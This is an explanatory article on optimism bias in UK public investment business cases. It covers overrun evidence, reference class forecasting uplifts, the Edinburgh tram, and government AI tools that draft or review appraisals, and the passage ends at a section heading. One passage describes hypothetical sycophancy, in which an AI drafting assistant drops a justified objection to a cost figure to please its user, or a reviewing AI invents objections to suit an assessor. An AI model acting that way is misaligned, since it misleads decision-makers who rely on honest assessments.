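# When AI advisors should challenge optimism in public investment appraisals

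## Business cases, their record of optimism, and the AI systems now used on them

A *business case* is a document that sets out why a public body should fund a project, what the project will cost and what it will deliver. Governments use business cases to choose between investments such as roads, hospitals, prisons and computer systems. In the United Kingdom, officials must prepare one for any significant spending decision. Completed projects tend to cost more and deliver less than their business cases predicted. Public bodies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help prepare and check project documents, so someone has to decide what these systems should do when an estimate looks too favourable.

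### From first proposal to funding decision

In an invented example, a project team expects a bypass around a congested town to cost £100 million. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases for Projects and Programmes* (2026) separates the people who make the case for such a road from the people who judge it. Officials in the sponsoring organisation write the business case and may bring in consultants for skills they lack, such as complex economic analysis. A senior responsible owner answers for the case and later for delivering the road. An approving authority accepts or rejects the case.

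Most projects go through three versions of the case, although a small, low-risk purchase may need only one. In the strategic outline case, the team argues that something has to change, lists possible remedies and narrows them to a shortlist. For the bypass, the long list might include better junctions, more buses and several routes. The outline business case contains the main *appraisal*, the assessment of the options' costs, benefits and risks before anyone makes a decision. Here the analysts might compare a northern route with a southern one and choose the northern. The full business case, written after suppliers have made their offers, records the contract, the funding and the delivery plan.

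The best-known result of an appraisal is the *benefit-cost ratio* (BCR), the present value of a project's benefits divided by the present value of its costs. To calculate present value, analysts give less weight to later sums. At the standard rate in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraisal, £1,000 of benefit five years away counts as £842 today. If the bypass brings shorter journeys and other benefits with a present value of £180 million, against costs of £100 million, its BCR is 1.8. When choosing projects, officials weigh risks, effects that nobody can price, and who gains and who loses alongside this ratio.

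Independent reviewers normally examine the case before each approval, in what the government calls a Gate Review. The review before approval of the outline case covers its assumptions, so it is a natural place to ask whether £100 million is enough. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), part of the Treasury, arranges further independent reviews for the largest projects, generally those costing more than £1 billion over their lifetime. A red rating from one of these further reviews means the project is not ready to proceed.

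The department then reviews the case itself, often through an investment committee. If the project's lifetime cost exceeds the limit the Treasury has delegated to the department, the Treasury must approve the case too. Under HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026), most cases get a desk-based review by the Treasury team that oversees the department's spending, and riskier or costlier ones go to a panel. The reviewers recommend approval, approval with conditions, or a "reset", meaning a substantial change to the project. Treasury ministers, or officials acting for them, then make the decision. For projects above £10 billion, the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the relevant Secretary of State decide. In local government, a mayor or councillors may make the decision.

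Many people read a cost estimate before a decision, but nearly all of them are reading a document that the project's sponsor wrote.

### Measuring and correcting an estimate

*Cost overrun* is actual cost minus estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate. If the bypass was estimated at £100 million and finally costs £130 million, the overrun is 30%. But if the team had raised its estimate to £120 million by the time of the full business case, the overrun measured from that estimate is about 8%. Any overrun figure should therefore be given with the estimate it is measured from.

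*Optimism bias* is a systematic, honest tendency to estimate costs and durations too low and benefits too high, as when engineers who believe in a bypass allow six months for groundworks that usually take nine. *Strategic misrepresentation* is the deliberate use of favourable estimates to win approval or funding, as when a team leaves out an expensive drainage problem it knows about because the full figure would cause the bid to fail. The two can produce the same number, but De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, treat optimism bias as unconscious and misrepresentation as conscious.

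One remedy is an *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar past projects turned out rather than on the plan for this one. *Reference class forecasting* (RCF) corrects an estimate using the recorded outcomes of a group of comparable completed projects, the reference class. For the bypass, an analyst might collect thirty finished bypasses, work out how far each overran its estimated cost, and adjust the new estimate to match. The *uplift* is the percentage added for expected overrun, so an uplift of 20% raises the bypass estimate from £100 million to £120 million. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out uplifts of this kind for British transport projects.

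The size of the uplift depends on how sure the funder wants to be. *P50*, *P70* and *P80* are the costs that a project is estimated to have a 50, 70 or 80 per cent chance of staying within. HM Treasury gives the example of a P90 for a new road, which is found by ranking comparable roads by cost and taking the one at the 90th percentile. By the same method, if five of ten comparable roads cost £115 million or less, seven cost £125 million or less and eight cost £135 million or less, those amounts are the P50, P70 and P80.

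*Contingency* is money included in an estimate or budget for risks that may occur, such as £8 million within the bypass budget for bad ground. Correcting an estimate by adding an uplift can count the same risk twice if the estimate already includes contingency.

### How optimistic business cases have been

The most influential British evidence is more than twenty years old. HM Treasury commissioned the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald to compare the plans and results of large public projects from the previous two decades, each worth more than £40 million in 2001 prices. The consultants started with 80 projects and found enough information on 50, among them the British Library, the Jubilee Line Extension and Sizewell B nuclear power station. Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) puts the average capital cost overrun at 38% across all the projects with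 usable data. For projects under traditional procurement, where the public body pays for construction itself, the average was 47%. (Mott MacDonald calls these percentages "optimism bias", whatever their cause. In the terms above, they are cost overruns.)

The averages for traditionally procured projects varied a great deal by type:

| Project type | Capital cost overrun | Overrun in duration of works |
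|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 34% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 15% |
| Equipment and development | 214% | 54% |
| All traditional projects | 47% | 17% |

Some of these rows are based on very few projects. The list of traditionally procured projects contains only one equipment and development project, a shiplift at the Faslane naval base, and only three standard civil engineering projects, all of them roads.

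The headline figure of 38% is a mean, and a few very bad projects pull it up. The median was 19%, so adding 38% to every estimate would have overshot for most projects. The average overrun was 21% when measured from the award of the contract. Mott MacDonald also removed contingency from the original estimates wherever it could identify it, so part of the recorded overrun may be money already set aside.

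Capital overruns averaged 1% in the study's Private Finance Initiative projects, in which private firms finance and build an asset and the public body pays for its use over many years. But Mott MacDonald measured these overruns from the full business case, when the team has already dealt with many of the risks, and counted only the extra capital that the public side had to pay. It measured traditional projects from the earlier strategic or outline case. The gap between 47% and 1% is therefore a poor guide to which form of procurement produces more honest estimates.

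Other studies from the period found smaller overruns. Mott MacDonald compared its results with a Treasury survey of 807 mostly smaller projects, where the average overrun from approval was 12% in 1994–95. The same survey had recorded 37.6% in 1990–91, which suggests that either estimating improved quickly or the mix of projects changed. Mott MacDonald could not fully reconcile the figures, but all the detailed studies found overruns on average, which is the safer conclusion.

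The 2002 study provides almost no useful evidence on benefits. It reports an average shortfall of 2%, but some business cases omitted the expected benefits, most projects had no review after completion, and the researchers often had to rely on interviewees' judgement.

The Department for Transport's *Local Authority Major Schemes Meta-evaluation report 2025* (2025) covers 36 English local transport schemes, ten of which had value-for-money results after opening. The median benefit-cost ratio for those ten fell from 6.4 in the forecasts to 5.2 in the results, a drop of about a fifth, mainly because the business cases had overestimated benefits. Reduced travel during the Covid-19 pandemic explains some of the gap, and results for the 26 schemes without them might be better or worse. Cost forecasts were much more accurate, with an average overrun of 3% across the 28 schemes with cost data. If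 this pattern is typical of local transport, a checker that looked only at costs would miss the larger error, which is in the benefits.

International estimates of the error are far higher. Oxford University's Saïd Business School reports research on 2,062 public investments in 104 countries in which forecasts overstated benefit-cost ratios (BCRs) by 50 to 200 per cent. *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* disputes conclusions about social welfare drawn from such data, because the data cover construction costs and first-year demand, while a road or railway may bring benefits for 60 years. In Britain, Chapman's *Project delivery performance* examined 138 major English road schemes completed between 2001 and 2016 and found that 93 per cent had a BCR of 1 or more. This is compatible with large forecast errors, since a road with a forecast BCR of 4 and an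 actual BCR of 2 still returned twice its cost. A project with an optimistic business case may therefore still be worthwhile, though the optimism can lead a government to choose it over a better one.

### The AI systems in use

An *AI advisor* is an AI system that drafts, checks or comments on an appraisal but leaves the decision to people. For example, it might flag the bypass team's groundworks figure as low and let the team respond. Several governments have systems that fit this description at least partly, but they do quite different jobs.

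Assure Assist, formerly called Scout, is software for reviewers of major British projects. Before a review, a team of assessors may spend days reading up to 150 documents. NISTA's *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects* describes how the software analyses these documents against the authority's review handbooks, ranks its findings and links each one to a page so that an assessor can check it. The tool gives assessors "lines of enquiry", or subjects to raise with the project team, but they still carry out the review. For the bypass, one line of enquiry might be the lack of a recent ground survey.

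In mid-2025 Government Project Delivery, the body for the civil service's project profession, reported that the tool halved preparation time and was over 90% accurate in mimicking human judgement about lines of enquiry. It has since given the figure as 92.5% and described the tool as ready to support reviews across the government's portfolio of major projects. The figure concerns only the choice of questions, so a tool could choose suitable ones 92.5% of the time and still give no indication of whether £100 million will pay for the road. And if the tool is judged against what human reviewers would ask, it will not be marked wrong for copying a blind spot they share, such as a habit of accepting benefit forecasts without challenge.

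Evidence about forecasting would require a different sort of test, a *backtest*, in which a method forecasts past projects using only what was known before they began. For example, a tester could give the system the 2012 business case for a road that opened in 2018, withhold all later information, and compare its forecast with the final cost. The tester should record the *signed error*, the forecast minus the actual cost, to distinguish optimism from pessimism. If the road cost £120 million, a forecast of £110 million has an error of minus £10 million and a forecast of £130 million has an error of plus £10 million. Without the signs, a system that always forecasts £10 million too low would look no worse than one that is £10 million too high as often as it is £10 million too low.

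Another NISTA tool comes closer to prediction. *Hacking major projects* (Jess Grindlay, 2026), written by the data science lead in NISTA's data team, lists a machine-learning "Early Warning System" among the team's products. The system uses data from past projects to indicate when a current one may be heading for trouble. However, the team supports projects that are already running, so its warnings are likely to come after the funding decision.

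Grindlay also describes Cub, a prototype meant to help delivery teams set up projects properly. She and her colleagues built it in a single day at a government hackathon in April 2026. It takes a project's initiation document and early scoping material and produces a plan, with a task board, a risk register and tracking of resources and costs. Her account includes no test of whether the plans are realistic.

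Treasury officials have HMT-GPT, an internal AI tool, and Microsoft's Copilot. In *Treasury*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Lucy Rigby (2026) said that officials use AI tools along with other evidence to draft policy, that the department does not use AI to draft legislation, and that staff guidance presents the tools as help with work, not a replacement for colleagues in decisions. Her answer does not establish that anyone uses HMT-GPT to write or assess a business case, though a general drafting tool could do either.

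Ukraine has gone further in building an assistant into the investment process. DREAM, the country's digital system for managing public investment, holds more than 12,900 projects. Many come from small local governments, where a preliminary study of even a minor project can take a team four weeks of full-time work. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *From policy to practice*, the assistant in 2026 explains the rules to people preparing projects. It draws its answers from a store of verified laws and manuals and cites the source of each. Focus groups who tried it in April rated it 4.33 out of 5, which gives some indication of how useful they found it but doesn't measure the quality of their estimates.

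In 2027 the Ukrainian assistant is due to move into quality assurance, where it would help appraisal teams find missing indicators and inconsistencies in feasibility studies, partly by comparing new submissions with validated past cases. It is due to start modelling alternative investments in 2028–29. The comparison with past cases could become a form of outside view, but only if the records include what projects cost and delivered. If they hold only approved feasibility studies, the assistant would be comparing new submissions with successful applications, whose forecasts are also prone to optimism.

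### Drafting for the sponsor and reviewing for the approver

These systems use different technologies, but whom they serve matters more for challenging optimism. An AI that drafts for a project's sponsor takes its instructions and figures from people who usually want the project to go ahead. If they give it a cost of £100 million for the bypass, it will write a clear and persuasive case using that figure, and this meets the usual standards of good drafting. It can still be the best placed to catch an error, because the team can easily change a weak assumption before anyone has announced a price. But if the team ignores the AI's warning, the approver may never learn about it.

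An AI that reviews for the approver starts from the finished document. It is not asked to make the project look good, and its findings go to people who can refuse funding. But it may have only what the project team chose to write down. A low figure for groundworks might reflect wishful thinking or a site visit that nobody mentioned.

*Sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy, could distort both the drafting and the reviewing of business cases. When a bypass manager tells a drafting assistant that the minister has already announced £100 million, a sycophantic system drops its objection to the figure. A sycophantic reviewing system working for an assessor who is known to distrust road schemes might produce objections that the evidence does not support. Having the approver use the AI instead of the sponsor therefore does not by itself make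 it accurate.

A single assistant can also do both jobs. The 2027 version of the DREAM assistant would help appraisers find gaps in a feasibility study and would also suggest ways to improve the project's economic and financial case. This could produce better projects, but applicants could also learn to satisfy the checker by expanding the risk table and tidying the indicators without changing a low estimate. Much will depend on whether the system compares the estimate with real outcomes or only checks that the document is complete and consistent.

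In the bypass example, suppose an AI advisor estimates the cost at £125 million, based on similar finished roads. The project team stands by its estimate of £100 million, citing a new ground survey and a firm quotation from a contractor. Using the AI's estimate would lower the BCR from 1.8 to 1.44, which might be enough to give another town's road priority for funding. British rules make clear who is responsible for the business case and who makes the funding decision, and they already require an explicit adjustment for optimism. Decision-makers still need one figure to rely on, so the question is whose estimate should stand when the AI and the project team differ.

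## What mandatory corrections for optimism have achieved

In 2003, the British government told officials to raise their own estimates by a percentage based on the record of past projects, even if they did not think those estimates were low. The results give some idea of what an AI advisor could achieve by making the same correction, and of how a project team can gradually weaken it.

### The British rule since 2003

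Before 2003 the Treasury dealt with optimism indirectly, through an implicit allowance for risk in the 6% discount rate that officials used to turn future sums into present values. Mott MacDonald objected that one allowance could not suit projects with very different risks, and that a high rate favoured projects whose costs came late.

The 2003 edition of the Green Book replaced this with an explicit adjustment. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes its three steps. Officials estimate the capital cost of each option, add a percentage based on the best available evidence, and reduce that percentage as they gain confidence in the estimate and bring the risks under control. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) puts the thresholds at £40 million for projects in general and £5 million for transport projects. The Treasury applied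 the rule to costs, durations and benefits, but the Department for Transport applied it only to costs.

The starting percentages came from Mott MacDonald's study of 50 projects. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* offers them to officials who have no better evidence. Each type of project has an upper figure, where the team starts, and a lower one for projects whose risks are well controlled. For standard civil engineering, such as the bypass, the capital cost figures are 44% and 3%. For non-standard civil engineering, such as a tramway, they are 66% and 6%. Neither figure is a true limit, and Mott MacDonald warned that overruns could exceed the upper one.

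To move from the upper figure towards the lower one, a team has to show that it has dealt with particular causes of overrun. Mott MacDonald attributed 35% of the overrun in non-standard civil engineering to inadequate business cases, 9% to poor information about the project and 2% to procurement. A team that proved it had fully dealt with the first cause would cut the 66% uplift by 35%, or about 23 percentage points, to 43%.

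The rule therefore requires officials to make a correction but leaves its size open to argument. The project's sponsor applies the correction and argues for any reduction, and the approving authority decides whether to accept the argument.

### How the transport uplifts work

The Department for Transport wanted its own figures, and Flyvbjerg produced them in 2004. He based the uplifts on 260 transport projects and varied them with the risk the funder would accept. A railway needed an uplift of 40% for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. Only three of the 46 railways in the sample were British. Planners were to reduce an uplift only when they had firm empirical evidence that risks had fallen.

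The department used this evidence in its appraisal guidance to set a scale of optimism uplifts that falls as the business case develops. By the later stages it also expects a *quantitative risk assessment*, in which the team lists what could go wrong, multiplies the cost of each event by its probability and adds up the results to get a risk allowance. Teams often use a computer simulation to combine the risks. They then add the optimism uplift to the total of the base cost and the risk allowance.

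The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) greatly enlarged the evidence. The department hired Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database incorporates Flyvbjerg's, and the number of roads rose from 172 to 977 and of railways from 46 to 355. In their peer review of this work, De Reyck and colleagues set the uplifts in force in January 2021 beside the average overruns in the new data:

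| Project type | Strategic outline case: uplift / average overrun | Outline business case: uplift / average overrun | Full business case: uplift / average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 44% / 48% | 15% / 25% | 3% / 22% |
| Railways | 66% / 56% | 18% / 33% | 4% / 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 66% / 55% | 23% / 32% | 6% / 28% |

The figures are fairly close at the first stage but far apart at the last. Part of the gap arises because the percentages apply to different amounts. The consultants measured overruns from the base cost, with all contingency removed, while the department adds its later uplifts to a figure that already includes the risk allowance. If the bypass has a base cost of £92 million and a risk allowance of £8 million, the department's 3% uplift at full business case raises the total from £100 million to £103 million. The new average of 22%, added to the base cost alone,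 gives about £112 million.

De Reyck and colleagues think the difference in starting point may explain the gap, but that requires a large enough risk allowance. In the example, the allowance would have to be about £17 million for the two methods to agree. If the team has been optimistic in listing and pricing its risks, an extra 3% will not make up the shortfall. Flyvbjerg and Budzier were more critical of the final uplift of 6% for railways and trams, which they considered too low and unsupported by the data.

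For computer projects, the correction may be too large. The department's first-stage uplift, taken from Mott MacDonald, was 200%, while the average overrun in the new data was 69%. De Reyck and colleagues doubted that the 200% was still accurate, or ever had been. Their doubt seems justified, because the only traditionally procured project in that category was a naval shiplift.

The update also has weaknesses. The consultants were surprised to find that the median road overran by 16% whether they measured from the strategic, outline or full business case. They suggested that construction risks stay hidden until work begins, and that planners cling to their first figure. But the published numbers are suspiciously regular. For roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, and buildings alike, the overrun at the 80th percentile is 17 percentage points higher at outline business case than at full business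 case, and 61 points higher at strategic outline case. Four different kinds of project are unlikely to produce identical gaps by chance. De Reyck and colleagues noticed that some of the early-stage values for roads in the accompanying spreadsheet were formulas based on the later ones, and that others matched to 13 decimal places. The early figures may therefore come more from a common adjustment than from separate records for each type of project, and an AI advisor that quoted them as measured results would overstate the evidence.

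The update gave the department figures for benefits as well as costs. On average, railways attracted 25% fewer passengers than forecast, and roads carried 5% less traffic. In the 219 British road projects with data, the average shortfall was 1%. These figures measure use in the early years after opening, not a scheme's value over its life.

The update did not include a test of the rule itself. De Reyck and colleagues asked for forecasts made with uplifts since 2004 to be compared with the projects' actual costs.

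### What the 2026 Green Book requires

The February 2026 edition of the Green Book still requires officials to adjust explicitly for optimism bias at the start of an appraisal, by raising costs and durations and lowering benefits. HM Treasury now tells them to look first at their own organisation's record and measure the average difference between what past appraisals predicted and what happened, using similar projects from their own organisation or from others like it. Only organisations without such evidence should use the generic percentages or, in transport, the department's guidance.

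Officials may still reduce the adjustment as they learn more about a project, but only in proportion to the risk they have prevented, and they must add the cost of prevention to the estimate. If the bypass starts with a £20 million uplift, and the team spends £2 million on ground investigations that remove a quarter of the risk, the uplift falls to £15 million and the total estimate falls from £120 million to £117 million.

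The remaining £15 million becomes contingency in the financial part of the business case, but the project team does not normally receive it. Because the government insures itself, the organisation uses the figure to judge what reserves it may need. Withholding the money from the team addresses a concern that Park reports from earlier critics of the method, who feared that a generous budget would encourage more spending.

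The Treasury also no longer allows officials to reject a project merely because its benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is below a threshold such as 2, and it says they should not use BCRs to compare projects with different objectives. A correction that lowers the bypass's BCR from 1.8 to 1.44 still matters when the team chooses between a northern and a southern route, but it should not determine whether the road is built.

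According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026), officials now have a short worked example of how to apply an optimism adjustment, and the government has begun to publish business cases for major projects consistently. Publication could matter more in the long run, since outsiders will be able to compare the estimates with the final costs. The National Audit Office, drawing on its past audits, describes over-optimism in public projects as persistent. It lists an organisation's culture of challenge among the factors behind it, and a percentage in a guidance document does not change that culture.

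### Who makes the correction elsewhere

Some governments no longer leave the correction to the project's sponsor. In Norway, the Ministry of Finance hires outside consultants to examine the largest state projects before parliament votes on them and to produce their own estimate of the range of possible costs. Parliament usually sets the spending limit at about the 85th percentile of that range, and the agency building the project works to a lower target near the 50th percentile. There is no standard percentage for the sponsor to argue down, but the consultants still have to persuade ministers to accept their figures.

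Under a budgeting reform for state transport projects in the 2000s, Danish officials originally added a fixed 50% to an early estimate and 30% to the later estimate that went to parliament, with most of the second addition held in a central reserve. This rule is stricter than the British one, but it applies the same correction to careful and careless estimates. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes Themsen's long-term study of a Danish public project costing several billion kroner, which found that reference class forecasting did not make the project's cost estimates more accurate. Themsen argued that the interests of the people who produce an estimate also influence the correction. Because he studied a single project, his finding shows that the method can fail, but not how often.

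Ireland's system is closer to Britain's. The sponsor of a national road has its own analysts prepare the appraisal under guidelines from the state agency Transport Infrastructure Ireland, and the agency checks the appraisal.

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok compared the accuracy of forecasts for 25 Hong Kong road projects with a benchmark of 863 similar projects. Their results supported using reference class forecasting (RCF), and they proposed several layers of control over contingency funds so that project managers could not easily spend them. The comparison shows how far past forecasts missed, but it cannot show whether budgets set using RCF held or whether officials had to follow the method.

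Researchers disagree about how many countries have a binding rule. Park lists Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands among those that followed Britain in making reference class forecasting mandatory. Cantarelli and colleagues name only Denmark, and describe the others as having used the method on individual projects. Park compared overruns before and after Britain's rule began, but none of the main studies that Cantarelli and colleagues tabulate does so for the arrangements in Norway, Denmark, Ireland or Hong Kong.

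### Whether overruns fell in Britain

Park collected data on 39 British transport projects, 35 of them roads, that were approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Each cost more than $100 million. The average overrun was 5%, compared with the 38% that Mott MacDonald had found across all procurement before the rule. The average fell from 47% to 4% for projects under traditional procurement. It rose from 1% to 9% for privately financed projects, but there were only 11 of these in the earlier group and eight in the later one.

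Park also compared Britain with the United States, which had not adopted RCF. The British budgets were set at P50, so about half the projects should have finished within budget, and 62% did. The budgets for the 68 American projects were set at P70, so about 70% should have finished within budget, but only 53% did. Park concluded that RCF had worked as its supporters promised.

The later British figures are encouraging, since an average overrun of 5% is small for projects of this size. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rule, because the 38% and 5% figures are not very comparable.

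Park measured each overrun from the estimate at construction approval, when the design was complete. Mott MacDonald measured its traditionally procured projects from the strategic or outline business case, when much less was known. Only its privately financed projects were measured from the final business case, though Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe the 2002 figures as starting there. Mott MacDonald's average overrun was 21% when measured from contract award, which is closer to Park's starting point. Using that figure removes about half of the apparent fall.

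The treatment of contingency exaggerates the fall further. Mott MacDonald removed contingency from the original estimates where it could, while Park left it in. If a road has a base estimate of £100 million, a contingency of £15 million and a final cost of £120 million, its overrun is 20% by Mott MacDonald's method and about 4% by Park's.

The two groups also differ in project type. Mott MacDonald's 50 projects included hospitals, prisons, power stations and computer systems, while nearly all of Park's were roads. Overruns may also have been falling before 2003. The Treasury's survey had recorded a steep drop in the early 1990s, and Mott MacDonald noticed an improvement in the years before its study, which it attributed to better risk management and tighter cost control.

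The mandatory uplift may also be too small to explain much of the result. If the 2021 uplift of 3% for roads at full business case also applied when Park's roads won approval, removing it from the estimates would raise the average overrun only from about 5% to about 8%. The rule may have had indirect effects, for instance by making teams price their risks more carefully, but the credit for those would belong to the whole appraisal system and not to the uplift alone.

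Park acknowledges two further limits. The study covers only completed projects, so it leaves out those that the government cancelled, which may include some of the worst. It also counts only cost growth after full design, although much of the growth happens during planning. Park does not discuss a bias that the study's dates introduce. A project approved in 2012 could enter the sample only if it was finished by 2018, so slow projects from the later years are missing, and slow projects are often in trouble.

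Even the later average is uncertain. The mean overrun across 39 projects was 5.28%, with a standard deviation of 39.69 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −8% to +18%. The true average could be a modest saving or a substantial overrun. It is very unlikely to be as high as 38%, but the top of the interval is only three percentage points below Mott MacDonald's 21%.

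The average also hides large differences between projects. The median project finished 4.76% under its estimate, so for most projects the estimate, including contingency, was too high. A few overran badly, the worst by 176%. The average for the other 38 projects was less than 1%. A uniform uplift adds slightly too much to most estimates and does almost nothing to protect the funder against the few large overruns.

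The American comparison helps to rule out a general improvement in estimating, but it does not isolate the effect of RCF, because Britain and the United States differ in how they let contracts, fund roads and define a final estimate. To make the budgets more comparable, Park recalculated the British ones at the higher P70 level, which turned an average overrun of 5% into an underrun of about 5%. American projects overran by about 8% on average. The difference was statistically significant across all projects but not for roads alone, which made up most of the sample.

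The share of projects within budget is also less conclusive than it looks. With 39 projects, a result of 62% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 77%, so the British budgets may have been as cautious as intended. The American shortfall is more certain, since 53% of 68 projects is too low to be explained by chance if the true rate is 70%. But British overruns varied more than American ones, so whatever the correction did for the average, it didn't make individual projects more predictable.

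Large British transport projects approved after 2003 appear to have come in near their final estimates on average. The rule may have contributed, but the fall of 33 percentage points does not measure its effect.

### How RCF compares with other methods

A correction can improve on an unaided estimate and still be worse than another forecasting method. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference class forecasting (RCF) published between 2001 and 2025. Most of the comparisons they found favour RCF, with conditions.

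The method works best early in a project. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that the method gave the most accurate forecasts before the design was complete. After that, statistical models using the detailed estimates were more accurate. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that the method beat two standard project management techniques, but only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

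Where estimates are already good, there may be little to correct. Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and found no clear reason for the road administration to adopt reference class forecasting (RCF), because its own method, based on data from past years, worked well enough. An AI advisor that applied an uplift calculated from British or international overruns would have made many Icelandic estimates worse.

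Correcting every project can also deprive the public of benefits, even when it improves the average forecast. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan applied RCF retrospectively to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The higher cost estimates would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that proved worthwhile, and the portfolio's overall economic performance would not have improved. The balance may be different for roads, since dams can have very large and long-lasting benefits, but the study shows why evaluations should measure more than the accuracy of cost forecasts.

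Several researchers have produced more accurate forecasts by combining the outside view with information about the project. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic found that, for Australian roads, a mixture of RCF and a conventional contingency was more accurate than the contingency alone. A detailed assessment of each project's risks may have been better still, but the sample for that comparison was small. In oil and gas, Natarajan found that machine-learning models trained on reference-class data forecast more accurately than RCF alone. De Reyck and colleagues expect machine learning to outperform RCF where a project has detailed plans, because a model can then forecast each activity separately. They still prefer RCF for the earliest appraisals, before such plans exist.

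Much of this research consists of backtests on finished projects. Backtests can show that a method would have produced a better estimate, but not what happens when a sponsor knows that the correction is coming and has a reason to resist it or to lower the first estimate in advance. The record of a project where a correction was actually applied is more informative about this.

### How Edinburgh's tram lost its uplift

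The Edinburgh tram was appraised under the British rules while they were new. Its planners applied an uplift for optimism bias, then removed it in stages. The project's costs overran by 52% in real terms. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reconstructed these events for the public inquiry. Flyvbjerg had written the 2004 uplifts and so had an interest in showing that they should have been used, but figures in the project's own documents support most of the account.

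The planners first reduced the uplift by changing the project's category. The guidance classed light rail as non-standard civil engineering, with a starting uplift of 66%. In 2005 the planners argued that theirs was a standard project because Britain had 40 years' experience of building such systems. That lowered the starting uplift to 44%, a figure based on only three projects, all roads.

The team then cut the 44% to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. Most of this progress was better procedures for handling risk, and nobody could know whether they worked until construction began. The engineering consultancy Arup warned that the method of averaging the reductions had probably made the uplift too small. The outline business case only partly explained the cut.

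In 2006 the team, with the agreement of Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, replaced the uplift entirely with a risk allowance that it believed was large enough to give a 90% chance of staying within budget. The allowance was 12% in 2006 and 15% in the final business case of December 2007. The planners said this was more cautious than the normal rule, which required only the average risk allowance plus 6%.

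The tram project's risk analysis of December 2007 did not add the required 6% uplift of £34 million to the average risk allowance, which was £38.6 million for both phases. Adding it would have brought the allowance to £72.6 million, which is £21 million more than the P90 figure of £51.6 million.

Even if the team had followed the rule, the tram would have gone far over budget. An allowance of £72.6 million was only about 14% of the base cost. According to the 2004 evidence on railways, an 80% chance of staying within budget required an allowance of 57%, and a 90% chance required nearly 70%. The department's sliding scale had reduced the allowance to a small uplift at the final stage, on the assumption that the team's own risk analysis would be sound by then.

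In Edinburgh that analysis was the weak point. It relied on the judgement of people close to the project, and running their judgements through a simulation made the result look precise without making it any less optimistic. The planners also relied heavily on contracts meant to pass risk to private firms. Mott MacDonald had attributed just 2% of the overrun on comparable projects to procurement, so even a perfect contract would have justified only a very small reduction.

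Government reviewers endorsed the approach to risk, and an independent review in 2007 accepted the estimate of £498 million for the tram's first phase. Transport Scotland told the team that a 12% allowance looked optimistic for a rail project, but the team and its partners replied that their procurement strategy gave the tram a different risk profile, and the project went ahead.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier found the team's approach broadly similar to that of other projects at the time. An AI reviewer given the guidance and the risk analysis could have found the missing £21 million by simple arithmetic. It would have needed the cost records of other railways to challenge the 15% allowance, and someone with the authority to refuse funding would have had to take its answer seriously.

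## Why estimates run low, and whether the cause matters

The Edinburgh tram inquiry could trace how the allowance for overruns shrank, but it could not establish whether the planners believed the smaller figure. Researchers have offered five explanations for low estimates: honest optimism, strategic misrepresentation, ordinary error in complex work, later changes of scope, and a selection process that favours whichever project looked cheapest. Any of these could explain why the bypass team estimated £100 million and the final bill was £125 million. Each leaves different evidence, and some leave almost none in a business case.

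### Optimism and misrepresentation

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people plan by picturing how the current work will go, and pay too little attention to how similar work went before. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's career. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in such projects, made his first guess without using what he knew of their record. He then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years to finish.

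A business case written in this way has a cost based entirely on the project's own plan, a timetable in which every task goes well, and no comparison with finished projects. An AI advisor can find these features, but they don't distinguish cases very well. Flyvbjerg reports that he and his colleagues had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts without finding one that used a reference class. Checking each assumption against records is more useful, for instance by comparing the six months allowed for groundworks with the nine that similar roads took. That can show that a figure is low, but not that the engineers sincerely believed it.

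The best evidence of strategic misrepresentation comes from people who have admitted to it. In an interview with the planning scholar Martin Wachs, one planner described repeatedly raising passenger forecasts and lowering cost estimates to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) cites this interview and a later one with a planner who said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." Such interviews show that deliberate underestimation happens, but not how common it is.

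An AI that reads only the submitted business case is unlikely to detect any of this. With the earlier drafts, it might find that the cost fell by £12 million in the week before submission with no change in the design. It might also notice that the cost plan omits a drainage problem recorded in an appendix's ground survey. Either discovery could have an innocent explanation. An assistant that drafts for the sponsor may see more than the approver's reviewer, because someone may tell it to get the total below £100 million.

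Flyvbjerg expects misrepresentation to matter most where political and organisational pressure is high, such as when cities compete for scarce national funds. An AI could consider that pressure when deciding which cases to examine closely, but an honest team may face it too.

### Error and changes of scope

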